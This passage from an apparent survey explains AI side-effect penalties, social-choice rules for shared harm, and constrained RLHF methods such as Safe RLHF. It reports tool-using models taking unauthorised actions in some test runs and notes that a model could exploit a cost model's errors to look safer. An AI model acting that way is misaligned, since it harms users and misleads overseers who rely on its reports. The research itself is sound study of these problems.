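By itself, this bonus encourages interference, because an agent could do more future tasks if it took the sushi from the customer. They therefore imagine a second agent that has done nothing since the start, and give credit only for tasks that both agents could complete. In a world without chance, the bonus for a task is based on the smaller of the two agents' values. With a discount factor of 0.9, if the real agent needs 2 steps and the idle one needs 5, their values are 0.81 and 0.59, so the bonus is based on 0.59. The agent gains nothing from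 making a task easier than it would otherwise have been. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in worlds without chance.

They compared the future-task bonus with a bonus for being able to return to the start. In a puzzle where the agent had to collect coins without trapping boxes, returning was impossible once it had collected a coin. The agent with the return bonus therefore trapped all the boxes, as did an agent with no bonus. When the future-task bonus was calculated exactly, the agent trapped neither box in the two-box puzzle, but the calculation ran out of memory with three boxes. When a neural network approximated the bonus, the agent trapped an average of 0.53 boxes in the two-box puzzle and 1.04 in the three-box puzzle.

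### Harm compared with what would have happened

Impact measures count changes to the world, whether or not those changes hurt anyone. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from a definition that many philosophers use, in which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it.

In their example, half of the patients with a disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, so 20% of all patients still die. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but only the second kills people who would have lived without it. Half of the 20% it kills would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1, compared with 0 for the first treatment.

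To compute the harm of an outcome, the agent compares the person's utility with what it would have been under a default action and counts only the shortfall. With U for the utility and h for the harm, it then maximises the average of

U − λh

At λ = 1, the first treatment scores 0.8 and the second 0.7. This scoring rule is a form of loss aversion that measures losses against what would otherwise have happened. Under this rule, a flood would count against A and B's robot only to the extent that the cellar would otherwise have stayed drier.

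The definition requires a causal model, since a trial can show how many treated patients died but not which of them would have lived without treatment. Richens and colleagues report that their method found drug doses that were significantly less harmful than the standard method's and no less effective. The designer still has to choose a default, such as a placebo or normal medical practice. Because harm is a loss of utility, the method can't detect damage to anything the utility function leaves out.

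*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) contrasts the counterfactual account with a rival causal one, on which a decision harms someone if it is a cause of the harm. Suppose two robots each cut a water main at the same moment, and either cut alone would have flooded the cellar. On a simple counterfactual test, neither robot did harm, because the other would have caused the flood anyway, but on a causal account both can be responsible. Richens and colleagues argue that a more detailed causal analysis can resolve such cases without giving up the counterfactual approach.

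### What other people can still do

AUP and the reachability measures assess the robot's own abilities, which can differ from those of the people around it. If the robot can climb over rubble, a blocked staircase barely affects what it can do, even if no tenant can get upstairs. Using the owners' and tenants' goals as AUP's auxiliary goals would help the robot protect what they want, but it would still estimate how well it could achieve those goals itself, rather than how well they could.

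In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) instead estimate what others will be able to achieve after the agent has finished. The agent multiplies this estimate by a *caring coefficient* and adds the result to its own reward. The designer can base the estimate on the average across the people who might come next or on whoever would be worst off. To discourage harm without rewarding help, the designer can also give no credit for leaving people better off than they were at the start.

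They tested the method in a simulated kitchen where someone else cooks after the agent. The table shows how many more steps the agent and the other cook each took than they would have if they had done their own task from the starting state without considering others.

| Task | No consideration: agent / next cook | Considering its own future tasks | Considering the next cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the fridge | 0 / impossible | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
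| Clean up peanuts | 0 / impossible | 1 / impossible | 2 / 0 |
| Put back the salt | 0 / impossible | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Preheat the oven | 0 / 0 | 1 / −2 | 1 / −2 |

Unlike the agent, the next cook is allergic to peanuts. When the agent considered only its own future tasks, it wiped the kitchen clean but didn't disinfect it. It also put the salt on a high shelf that was convenient for itself but not for a shorter cook.

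A higher caring coefficient did not always improve the outcome. In another test, two agents had to build boxes in a workshop with a single key. With a coefficient of zero, the first agent left without returning the key, so the second could build nothing. With a small coefficient, the first agent returned the key and lost little by doing so. With a much larger one, it also carried materials for the second agent, but it lost more from this than the second agent gained.

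Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may do harm if it misjudges what others want, and that people's gains may be on very different scales. An agent might also avoid finishing its task, because it receives the penalty only at the end. They prove that this can't happen if future rewards count in full, every step has a negative reward and the agent has a way to finish.

### Useful changes and small steps

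An impact measure doesn't distinguish changes people want from changes they don't. If repairing the boiler raises what the robot could achieve on heating from 2 to 10, AUP penalizes it for 8 points of change, the same as for wrecking a working boiler. Counting only decreases would fix this, but then the robot would have less reason to leave its off-switch alone. In the tests by Turner and colleagues, finishing the task also made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so agents with λ above 1 never finished. Saisubramanian and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using slack on the task.

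Damage can also be hard to detect when it builds up gradually. If a designer ignores penalties below 0.1 per step to allow for noisy estimates, a robot could cause 0.05 units of damage a hundred times without being penalized. The designer can prevent this by applying the cut-off to the running total.

### Beyond gridworlds

The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which means a trillion pairs in a world with a million states. AUP needs only one set of estimates for each auxiliary goal. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report that a later version of AUP worked well with a single auxiliary goal in SafeLife, a more complicated simulated environment.

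In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt this approach to language models by replacing AUP's auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers. They report far fewer ethical violations in text-based games without a loss of reward. Using overseers makes the method easier to apply to these models, but someone has to choose what the overseers look for, whereas Turner and colleagues could use random goals.

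Language models that use tools cause side effects while completing ordinary tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the model took an action the user had not authorised, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. This also happened in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls this combination "harmful success" in coding agents, and points out that a completed task may reassure users so that they don't notice the damage.

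In the tests with email, calendars and tickets, violations were most common when requests were ambiguous, occurring in 38.8% of runs. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) found that none of its trained models learned to ask for clarification when a request could refer to more than one contact. If a user has two contacts named Anna, an impact penalty might not help much, because messaging the wrong one may not change what the agent can do later any more than messaging the right one. The agent would have to ask which Anna the user meant.

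## What changes when the gains belong to different people or agents?

In most of the calculations so far, harm was one number that the robot weighed against the gains. In practice A and B pay for the damage, and an option that is good for the pair can be bad for one of them. Suppose each owner loses 0.3 for every unit of harm. The options are then worth:

| Option | To A | To B | Sum | To the worse-off owner |
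|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fast | 6 | −2 | 4 | −2 |

Both owners now prefer Careful to Wait. They disagree about Fast, which is A's favourite and B's last choice.

A robot that maximises the sum chooses Fast. This is the same as putting a weight of 0.6 on harm, because each unit of harm takes 0.3 from each of two people. Maximin can be applied across people as well as across one agent's objectives. Here it selects Careful, because Fast would leave B with a loss of 2.

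Another rule comes from the bargaining theory that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. The parties start from a *fallback*, what each gets if they can't agree, and discard every option that leaves someone below it. For each remaining option, they multiply their gains over the fallback, then choose the option with the highest product. With Wait as the fallback, B's loss rules out Fast. Careful has a product of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and Wait has a product of 0, so *Nash bargaining* selects Careful. If A and B are willing to choose by lottery, the best bargain is to choose Fast about 5.5% of the time and Careful otherwise. A then expects 0.8 and B expects 0.36, which raises the product to 0.29.

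Some rules fall between the sum and maximin. Vamplew and colleagues describe one called the *generalised Gini* function, which sorts people's values from lowest to highest and gives more weight to the lower ones. If the worse-off owner's value has weight w and the other's has weight 1 − w, Careful scores 0.5 and Fast scores 6 − 8w, so the robot chooses Careful when w is above about 0.69. The rule makes the same choice as the sum when w is 0.5 and becomes maximin when w is 1.

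### What each rule assumes

The best-known argument for the sum is Harsanyi's theorem, but it requires only a weighted sum of the members' utilities and doesn't fix the weights. If B's points count more than 2.2 times as much as A's, the sum selects Careful. Equal weights make sense only if a point means the same to A and B, which their choices can't establish. Choices between gambles don't determine the zero or the unit of each person's scale, so B's numbers would describe the same preferences if they were all multiplied by 3.

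Harsanyi also argued that an impartial person should imagine having an equal chance of being A or B. Such a person would expect 2 points from Fast and 0.5 from Careful. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment to assess the basic institutions of a society, but rejected equal odds and gave priority to the worst-off group.

The economist Peter Diamond objected that Harsanyi's assumptions leave out fairness. Suppose a second fast plan starts on B's half and leaves A with −2 and B with 6. Each plan has a sum of 4, and a coin toss between them has an expected sum of 4. Harsanyi's assumptions require the group to be indifferent between all three, though many people would consider the toss fairer than choosing the plan that favours A. A defender can reply that if unfairness matters to the owners, their utilities should already reflect it.

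Maximin requires knowing whether A or B is worse off, but it doesn't require an exchange rate between their gains. If B starts out 10 points better off than A, A remains the worse-off owner under every option, and maximin selects Fast, which leaves A with 6 and B with 8.

Nash's rule avoids both comparisons. He proved that when lotteries are available and some outcome is better for both parties than the fallback, only the product rule meets four conditions:

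- No other available outcome is better for one party without being worse for the other.
- If the parties are in interchangeable positions, they gain equally.
- Changing the zero or the unit of one party's scale makes no difference.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.

Vamplew and colleagues report that some researchers favour the Nash product for fair multi-objective learning because of the third condition. The disadvantage is that the fallback can determine the result. Suppose that without an agreement, the owners get a bad contractor who leaves A at 0 and B at −3. The product is then 0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75 for Careful and 6 × 1 = 6 for Fast, so the rule selects Fast because B would fare worse than A without an agreement.

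| Case | Sum | Maximin | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | Fast | Careful | Careful |
| B starts 10 points better off | Fast | Fast | Careful |
| B's points multiplied by 3 | Careful | Careful | Careful |
| Without a deal, A gets 0 and B gets −3 | Fast | Careful | Fast |

A designer who uses the product also has to discard the options below the fallback first. Otherwise, an option that leaves each owner 2 points below the fallback would score (−2) × (−2) = 4 and beat Careful.

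If A can pay B, much of the disagreement disappears. Suppose a point is worth the same amount of money to both owners. If the robot works fast and A pays B the equivalent of 4 points, each ends up with 2, which is better for both than Careful. The same is true of any payment between 2.5 and 5.5 points. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, define an *externality* as an effect that an AI system has on others without their agreement and without compensation. By that definition, the 10 units of damage are an externality if A orders the fast repair without consulting or paying B, but not if B has agreed to it for a price. This works only if B regards money as adequate compensation, which is plausible for wet plaster but not for an injury.

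### When each owner has a separate robot

A single robot can apply whichever rule its owners agree on. Now suppose that A and B each have a robot, and that neither controls the other's. Working fast instead of carefully gains a robot's owner 2 points and does 5 units of damage, which costs each owner 1.5. The results for A and B are:

| | B's robot works carefully | B's robot works fast |
|---|---|---|
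| **A's robot works carefully** | 0 and 0 | −1.5 and 0.5 |
| **A's robot works fast** | 0.5 and −1.5 | −1 and −1 |

Each owner ends up 0.5 points better off if their robot works fast, whatever the other robot does. But if both robots work fast, both owners do worse than if both robots had worked carefully. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

If each robot learns by trial and error and its only reward is its owner's result, we should expect both to learn to work fast. Neither designer has misunderstood what their client wants. Each robot's reward includes the harm, but only the half that its own owner bears. With ten owners who each lose 0.3 per unit, they would lose 15 points in total from one fast repair, and the owner who ordered it would still be 0.5 points better off.

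### The collective-risk dilemma

In the example with two robots, every careful repair prevents some damage. Other shared harms have a threshold. If a water main bursts only above a certain pressure, a small reduction may prevent no damage, while a slightly larger one prevents the whole flood.

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment on a *collective-risk dilemma*, in which the members of a group have to reach a shared target through individual contributions and each stands to lose if the group misses it. Six players received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept the rest of their money, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they had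 a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the version of the game.

The simplest way to reach the target is for everyone to give €20. The table compares what each player can expect to take home if everyone does this and if nobody gives anything.

| Risk of loss after missing the target | Everyone gives €20 | Nobody gives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
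| 10% | €20 | €36 |

At a risk of 10%, players who care only about their own earnings should let the group fail, and at 50% they have nothing to gain from success. At 90%, everyone does far better if the group succeeds. Yet only about half of the groups reached the target at 90%, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which later repeated that version of the game. Six players who picked €0, €2 or €4 at random every time would reach €120 in slightly more than half of games.

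Even selfish players can have a reason to contribute when missing the target carries a 90% risk of losing the money they have left. If the other five give €100 between them, a player who adds the last €20 is certain to keep €20, while one who gives nothing has only a 10% chance of keeping €40. But if the others give nothing, no single player can reach the target, and any contribution is wasted. A player's best choice therefore depends on what the others will do, so trust matters as much as generosity.

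A group that collects €118 does worse than one that collects nothing, because it has paid almost the full amount and still faces the 90% risk. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that contributions rose when the risk was high, but that most groups narrowly missed the target.

Cooperation also depends on whether the players know where the threshold is. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* found that when people know its location, the fear of crossing it makes cooperation almost certain, even if they don't know how bad crossing it would be. When they don't know where it is, the game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma and cooperation collapses.

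The euro game shows why. Suppose the target is equally likely to be anywhere between €100 and €140, the fund stands at €120, and each player has €20 left. One more euro raises everybody's chance of keeping their money by 2.25 percentage points. That is worth 45 cents to each of the other five players, but the giver loses about 12 cents on balance, because they had a 55% chance of keeping the euro they gave. If the target were known to be €121, the same euro would decide whether all six kept their money. This is a reason to measure the pressure at which the main bursts and tell both robots, A and B.

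Unequal players also have to agree on what a fair share is. In the later experiment, the six players started with €20, €30, €40, €40, €50 and €60. If each gave €20, the poorest would keep nothing and the richest would keep €40. If each gave half, the contributions would range from €10 to €30. Both schemes raise €120, so the target alone doesn't determine what each player should give. The paper's title indicates that the players divided the effort unjustly.

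In all of these experiments, people played for small sums. The experiments show that a shared interest in avoiding a loss is not enough for a group to avoid it, but software agents may behave better or worse than people.

### Making separate agents hold back

One remedy is to reward each robot for the other owner's results as well. When a robot works fast, its owner's result rises by 0.5 and the other owner's falls by 1.5. If the robot adds c times the other owner's result to its own reward, it will work carefully whenever c is above 1/3. Here c plays the same role as the considerate agent's caring coefficient. But either owner can gain 0.5 points by secretly setting c to zero in their own robot, so the owners now face the dilemma that the robots faced before.

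Another remedy is a shared penalty. Both robots could lose 0.6 points of reward for every unit of damage to the building, whichever robot caused it. A robot that worked fast would then gain 2 points and lose 3. Nobody would have to find out which robot burst the pipe, which helps when damage is hard to trace. But A's robot would also lose reward for the mistakes of B's robot, so it would have more trouble learning which of its own actions were harmful. In a building with a hundred robots, the other robots would cause nearly all the variation in each robot's reward.

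The owners could also make a binding agreement that both robots will work carefully, with a fine of more than 0.5 points for breaking it. Each owner would then get 0 instead of −1. The agreement requires someone who can detect a breach and collect the fine.

Communication can help even when agreements aren't binding. In the experiment in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected, even when the groups were culturally mixed. Communication helped because cooperative players kept contributing after their group had fallen behind, but it did not change the behavior of genuine free riders. A selfishly trained robot resembles the free riders, so letting two such robots exchange messages might change little.

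Outside rules do not depend on goodwill. A city could forbid fast repairs or tax the damage. Korinek and Balwit prefer taxes to a complete ban when some amount of a harmful activity is worth having. With a tax of 0.3 per unit, the owner who orders a fast repair loses 3 points, the total harm to both owners, so a repair that gains only 2 is no longer worth doing fast. An urgent repair that gains 4 is still worth doing fast, and it leaves the owners 1 point better off together. A ban would have prevented both fast repairs. The city can also give the tax revenue to the people who suffer the damage.

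The political economist Elinor Ostrom argued for a *polycentric* approach, in which authority is divided among many smaller bodies that each govern part of a common problem. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* compared this approach with one based more on global cooperation, using student volunteers in a version of the collective-risk game. The results favoured the polycentric approach.

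### Aligned with the operator or with society

Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment. In *direct alignment*, an AI system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of the effect on others. In *social alignment*, its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. If A alone operates the repair robot, the robot is directly aligned when it chooses Fast. Whether that choice is also socially aligned depends on what the group as a whole prefers.

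They illustrate the difference with a man who builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network and then learns that it increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, the system has failed to reflect his goals, which is a problem of direct alignment. If he doesn't care and changes nothing, the problem is social alignment. Better engineering would help only in the first case, even though the software and its effects are the same in both.

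The benchmark of *ideal social alignment* assumes that society ranks all the relevant options and fully controls the system. Designers could then use a social welfare function, such as the sum of individual utilities or the utility of the worst-off person (maximin). But such a ranking may not exist. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result.

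Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a *partial ordering*, which ranks two options only where people broadly agree. A system is socially aligned if it never chooses against that ordering. A and B both prefer Careful to Wait, so a robot that waited would be socially misaligned. The ordering does not rank Careful against Fast, so a socially aligned robot could choose either. Strict priority on avoiding harm would require nearly the opposite, making the robot wait even though the owners, who share the harm, agree that some of it is worth accepting.

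Counting more people can change the answer. Suppose a tenant also loses 0.3 for every unit of harm and gains nothing from the repairs. The tenant then loses 1.5 under Careful and 3 under Fast. The sum is 0 for Wait, −0.5 for Careful and 1 for Fast, so Fast still has the highest sum. Maximin and Nash bargaining now select Wait, because neither kind of repair leaves everyone at 0 or better. There is no longer any pair of options that all three people rank the same way. Korinek and Balwit note that larger groups generally agree on less, though they expect near-universal agreement on a few matters, such as avoiding human extinction.

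Society usually puts its rules on the operator and relies on the operator to control the system. As Korinek and Balwit point out, this works only if the operator obeys the rules and the system does what the operator wants. If either condition fails, rules that apply directly to the system can help. A required limit on damage would bind A's robot even if A didn't care about B, and would also protect B if A meant well but programmed the robot badly. Such rules can also be easier to check. Korinek and Balwit argue that it is easier to tell whether a lending algorithm is biased than whether individual loan officers are.

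LaCroix (2026) goes further in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* and treats alignment as a question of governance. On this view, we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve it, rather than whether it is aligned in the abstract. The tenant example shows why we need to ask "for whom", since adding one person reversed the choice under two of the three rules.

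### Training an agent to respect ranked values

Once people have agreed on some values, a designer still has to make an agent respect them while it pursues its own task. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) starts with a single value, civility. In the paper's simulation, an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can quickly throw the rubbish aside, which may hit a passer-by, or take longer and carry it to a bin. The method creates a reward under which the agent learns to use the bin and still reach work.

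Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, extend this to several values in order of importance. The agent's own goal becomes one of the values, which they call achievement. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (2023), an earlier version of the work, achievement may never come first, because the end doesn't justify the means. The method has three steps:

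1. Find all the policies that are best under some weighted sum with positive weights.
2. Among them, pick the best one by strict priority, comparing the most important value first.
3. Use linear programming to find small weights that make this policy better than all the others, and train the agent on the weighted sum.

The method relies on a theorem that, with finitely many states and actions, some set of positive weights leads to the same best policies as strict priority. This does not contradict Skalse and Abate, who required a reward to rank all policies correctly, because here the reward only has to identify the best ones.

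The 2023 paper tests the method on a simulated car that has to reach its destination without hitting pedestrians or driving over bumpy ground. Safety comes first, comfort second and achievement last. The car gets 14 achievement points for arriving and loses 1 for every step before that. It loses 10 safety points for a collision and 10 comfort points for driving over a bumpy area. A car that optimized only for arriving would average 10 on achievement, −20 on comfort and −7.5 on safety. The trained car scored 6 on achievement and 0 on both comfort and safety, so it gave up 4 achievement points and avoided all collisions and bumpy ground.

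The weights that produced this behaviour were 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, the reverse of their order of importance. On this map even a low weight on safety is enough to prevent collisions, so the ordering is not an error. But with these weights a collision takes only 5.5 points off the car's score. If a new shortcut saved eight steps but meant hitting a pedestrian, taking it would raise the weighted sum by 2.5 points. The guarantee applies to the environment the designer calculated the weights for, and an inspector who read them as the car's priorities would be badly misled.

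The method also needs a complete model of that environment, and its running time rises steeply with the number of values. In a synthetic test with seven positions along each dimension, the calculation took about 49 seconds for five values, 12 minutes for six and nearly five hours for seven. Almost every larger case took more than ten hours. The first step takes nearly all of this time and doesn't depend on the ranking, so if people change the order of their values, the designer can find new weights in a fraction of a second.

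### When people rank the values differently

A single ranking of objectives does not help if one person puts speed above comfort and another does the opposite. *Pluralistic alignment* is the attempt to build AI systems that serve people with different values. In Vamplew and colleagues' jury-pluralistic approach, the system applies a welfare function, such as the generalised Gini or the Nash product, to people's separate scores. They warn that a single utility function fixed in advance may represent only average preferences and neglect minorities. Voting on a set of ready-made policies would avoid this, but it takes time and is subject to the problems Condorcet and Arrow described.

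Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning: an ethical perspective*, show that even an agreed rule can be hard to carry out. In their example, an autonomous truck delivers to two large clients, and its score is the number of deliveries to the client who gets fewer. If the truck always acts the same way in the same situation, it keeps serving one client and scores 0. It has to remember past deliveries to alternate between the clients.

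Suppose an agent makes ten deliveries a day for two clients. If it alternates between them, each gets five. If it instead tosses a coin each morning and serves one client all day, each still gets five on average, but every day one of them gets nothing and might end the contract. Scoring the fairness of the average outcome rates the two policies equally, while scoring each day's outcome and averaging the scores rates alternating higher.

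The system also has to find out what people want. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approaches this by learning from preferences, but suitable data are scarce. Vamplew and colleagues consider the PRISM project a major step forward. It collected ratings of language model answers from an unusually diverse group, covering qualities such as factuality, safety and helpfulness. Participants also reported how much each quality mattered to them. However, all of the content is in English, and the participants were online workers.

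In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose an agent that, like Harland's earlier one, switches policies when a person seems displeased. It starts with the policy most likely to suit the user, and it can store a profile for each person and load the right one when the user changes. The researchers report no experiments, and they acknowledge that the agent corrects itself only after it has done something unwelcome. They suggest that it should also explain itself and make amends.

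Profiles work well for preferences that affect only the current user, such as how much the robot talks, but less well for shared harm. If A is at home and pleased with the fast repair while B is away, the robot will treat A's reaction as approval and keep working fast, even though B bears half the cost of the damage.

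## How do language models weigh being useful against causing harm?

Developers usually want a chatbot's language model to be both helpful and harmless, but these aims conflict when a useful answer could also do damage. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to repair a gas boiler. The model can refuse, give a partial answer that explains the danger and what to tell an engineer, or give full instructions. If we reuse the numbers from the robot's table, refusing corresponds to Wait, with no gain and no harm. The partial answer corresponds to Careful, with a gain of 4 and a harm of 5, and full instructions to Fast, with 10 of each.

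A developer can influence how a language model weighs usefulness against harm through training rewards and a document that sets out the model's priorities. Only tests can establish whether the model then behaves as intended.

### Weighted rewards

The most common way to train a chatbot to suit people's preferences is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a separate *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer by giving each one a score. A lead of 1 point means a predicted chance of about 73% that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. The developer then trains the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

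With only one score, each person who compares answers has to decide privately how much harm is acceptable in a very helpful answer. A developer can make that decision openly by training a separate reward model for each objective and adding up the weighted scores. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, objects that fixed weights assume a single correct trade-off, although a medical service and a writing tool may need different ones. The dent in the Pareto front is also a problem here, because no weight on harm would make the model choose the partial answer about the boiler.

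Paunova lists other ways to combine the scores, including a safety check that overrides everything else, a strict order of priority, and multiplication. Multiplying penalises a single bad score heavily. For example, an answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness has the same average as one that scores 0.5 on both, but the square roots of their products are 0.3 and 0.5, so multiplication favours the balanced answer.

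A developer can also choose how to weight the objectives after training. In Rewarded Soups, the developer trains a separate copy of the model for each objective, then takes a weighted average of the copies' parameters. Changing the proportions makes the model more cautious or more helpful without further training. According to Paunova, these mixtures come close to the Pareto front.

### A separate price for harm

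Many newer methods build on the work of Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, who put a cap on harm and let the training process find the price. Their method works as follows:

1. Paid workers label an answer as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.
2. The workers rank answers to the same question twice, by helpfulness and by harmlessness. If the question is how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness.
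3. A reward model learns the first ranking. A *cost model* learns the second, and uses the safety labels to place the boundary between safe and unsafe answers at a cost of zero.
4. The language model learns to maximise the average reward, while an adjustable Lagrange multiplier holds the average cost to a limit.

The workers agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of the time) than when they gave a single overall preference (62%).

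Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small model, in three rounds. On their own test questions, the share of answers that people judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Based on the human ratings, people would prefer the final model to the original about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. From the second round on, the researchers also added questions that had provoked bad answers from the model, so some of the improvement may come from better training data rather than from the cap.

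They also compared the method with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still worse than the adjustable weight. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, judged these comparisons. Some fixed weight between those tested might have matched the adjustable one, but finding it would have required more training runs.

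### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a harm score of zero or less. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they capped the average score instead. Paunova classifies this cap as a hard constraint, but it allows individual answers to be harmful.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem *safety compensation* in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Suppose a model gives one answer with a harm score of −10 and another with a score of 5. The average is −2.5, which is within the limit, although the second answer is unsafe. Similarly, the repair robot's harmless jobs in the empty shed lowered its average enough to let it work fast in the building.

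To fix this, they count a negative cost as zero, so an extremely safe answer can't offset an unsafe one. The two answers then have an average cost of 2.5, all of it from the unsafe one. Training raises the penalty on unsafe answers as long as any remain, up to a fixed maximum, and never lowers it. When an answer is safe, the model learns only from its helpfulness.

Peng and colleagues compared this method with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other:

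| Starting model | Training method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None of the three | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | Peng and colleagues | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None of the three | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
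| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Peng and colleagues | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF stayed well within its limit on both models, but about 9% of Alpaca's answers and 23% of Llama's were still unsafe by the cost model's standard. The new method reduced these shares to about 4% and 9%, and the average helpfulness score rose slightly on both models.

GPT-4 rated far fewer answers safe than the cost model did, partly because it rated answers to a different set of questions. Even so, more than a quarter of the best method's answers failed GPT-4's test. Because the penalty is capped, a large enough reward for helpfulness can also outweigh some harm.

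### Limiting the worst answers

The average also doesn't show how bad the worst answers are. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the full distribution of harm before and after training. They sort each model's answers from least to most harmful and compare the two lists position by position. Ideally, the trained model's answers are no more harmful at any position and less harmful at some. This is stochastic dominance, which Tarsney used to justify a threshold for risk. A designer can also give more weight to the harmful end of the list, which produces a limit similar to a cap on CVaR.

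The training target is less strict than this comparison. It requires harm scores to fall by an average of at least 10 across all positions, but counts any increase as zero. Suppose training lowers the scores by 30 in the safer half of the list and raises them by 10 in the more harmful half. This counts as an average reduction of 15, so the model meets the target even though its worst answers have become more harmful. The guarantee covers the worst answers only if scores don't rise at any position. Chittepu and colleagues report that the increases typically shrink towards zero by the end of training.

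Before this training, 55% of the answers from Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, were safe. Safe RLHF raised the share to 93%. Seven versions of the training that weighted the positions differently reached between 88% and 97%, and five of them beat Safe RLHF. The version that concentrated on the most harmful answers was the safest, but it was less helpful than Safe RLHF. The cost model that guided the training also scored these results, so a language model that had learned to exploit the cost model's errors would look safer than it was.

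As an independent check, GPT-4o-mini compared answers to harmful requests from HarmBench, which the researchers had not used in training. The version with the best cost-model score was less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%. This difference is not convincing, because the shares varied by around 7 percentage points between training runs. A version that put gradually more weight on worse answers had a clearer advantage, with less harmful answers in 30.4% of comparisons and more harmful ones in 20.7%.

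### Guarantees, stability and expense

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit on average harm, and adds a guarantee that holds with high probability. Because this guarantee covers only the average, the model can still give occasional harmful answers.

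When training uses an adjustable penalty for harm, sometimes only the average of the policies from all the training rounds stays within the cap on harm, but companies normally release the final model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies the training so that the final model itself converges.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to questions that include images. It divides the combined score by 1 + λ, where λ is the multiplier on harm, which keeps the score from becoming very large as λ increases. Reward and harm have equal weight at λ = 1, and harm has 90% of the weight at λ = 9.

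Safe RLHF also takes a lot of computation because the developer has to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) tries to reduce this computation by building on direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates its answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, the approach that Safe RLHF was meant to replace. Researchers have therefore not settled on one way to enforce even a simple cap.

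### Partial answers instead of refusals

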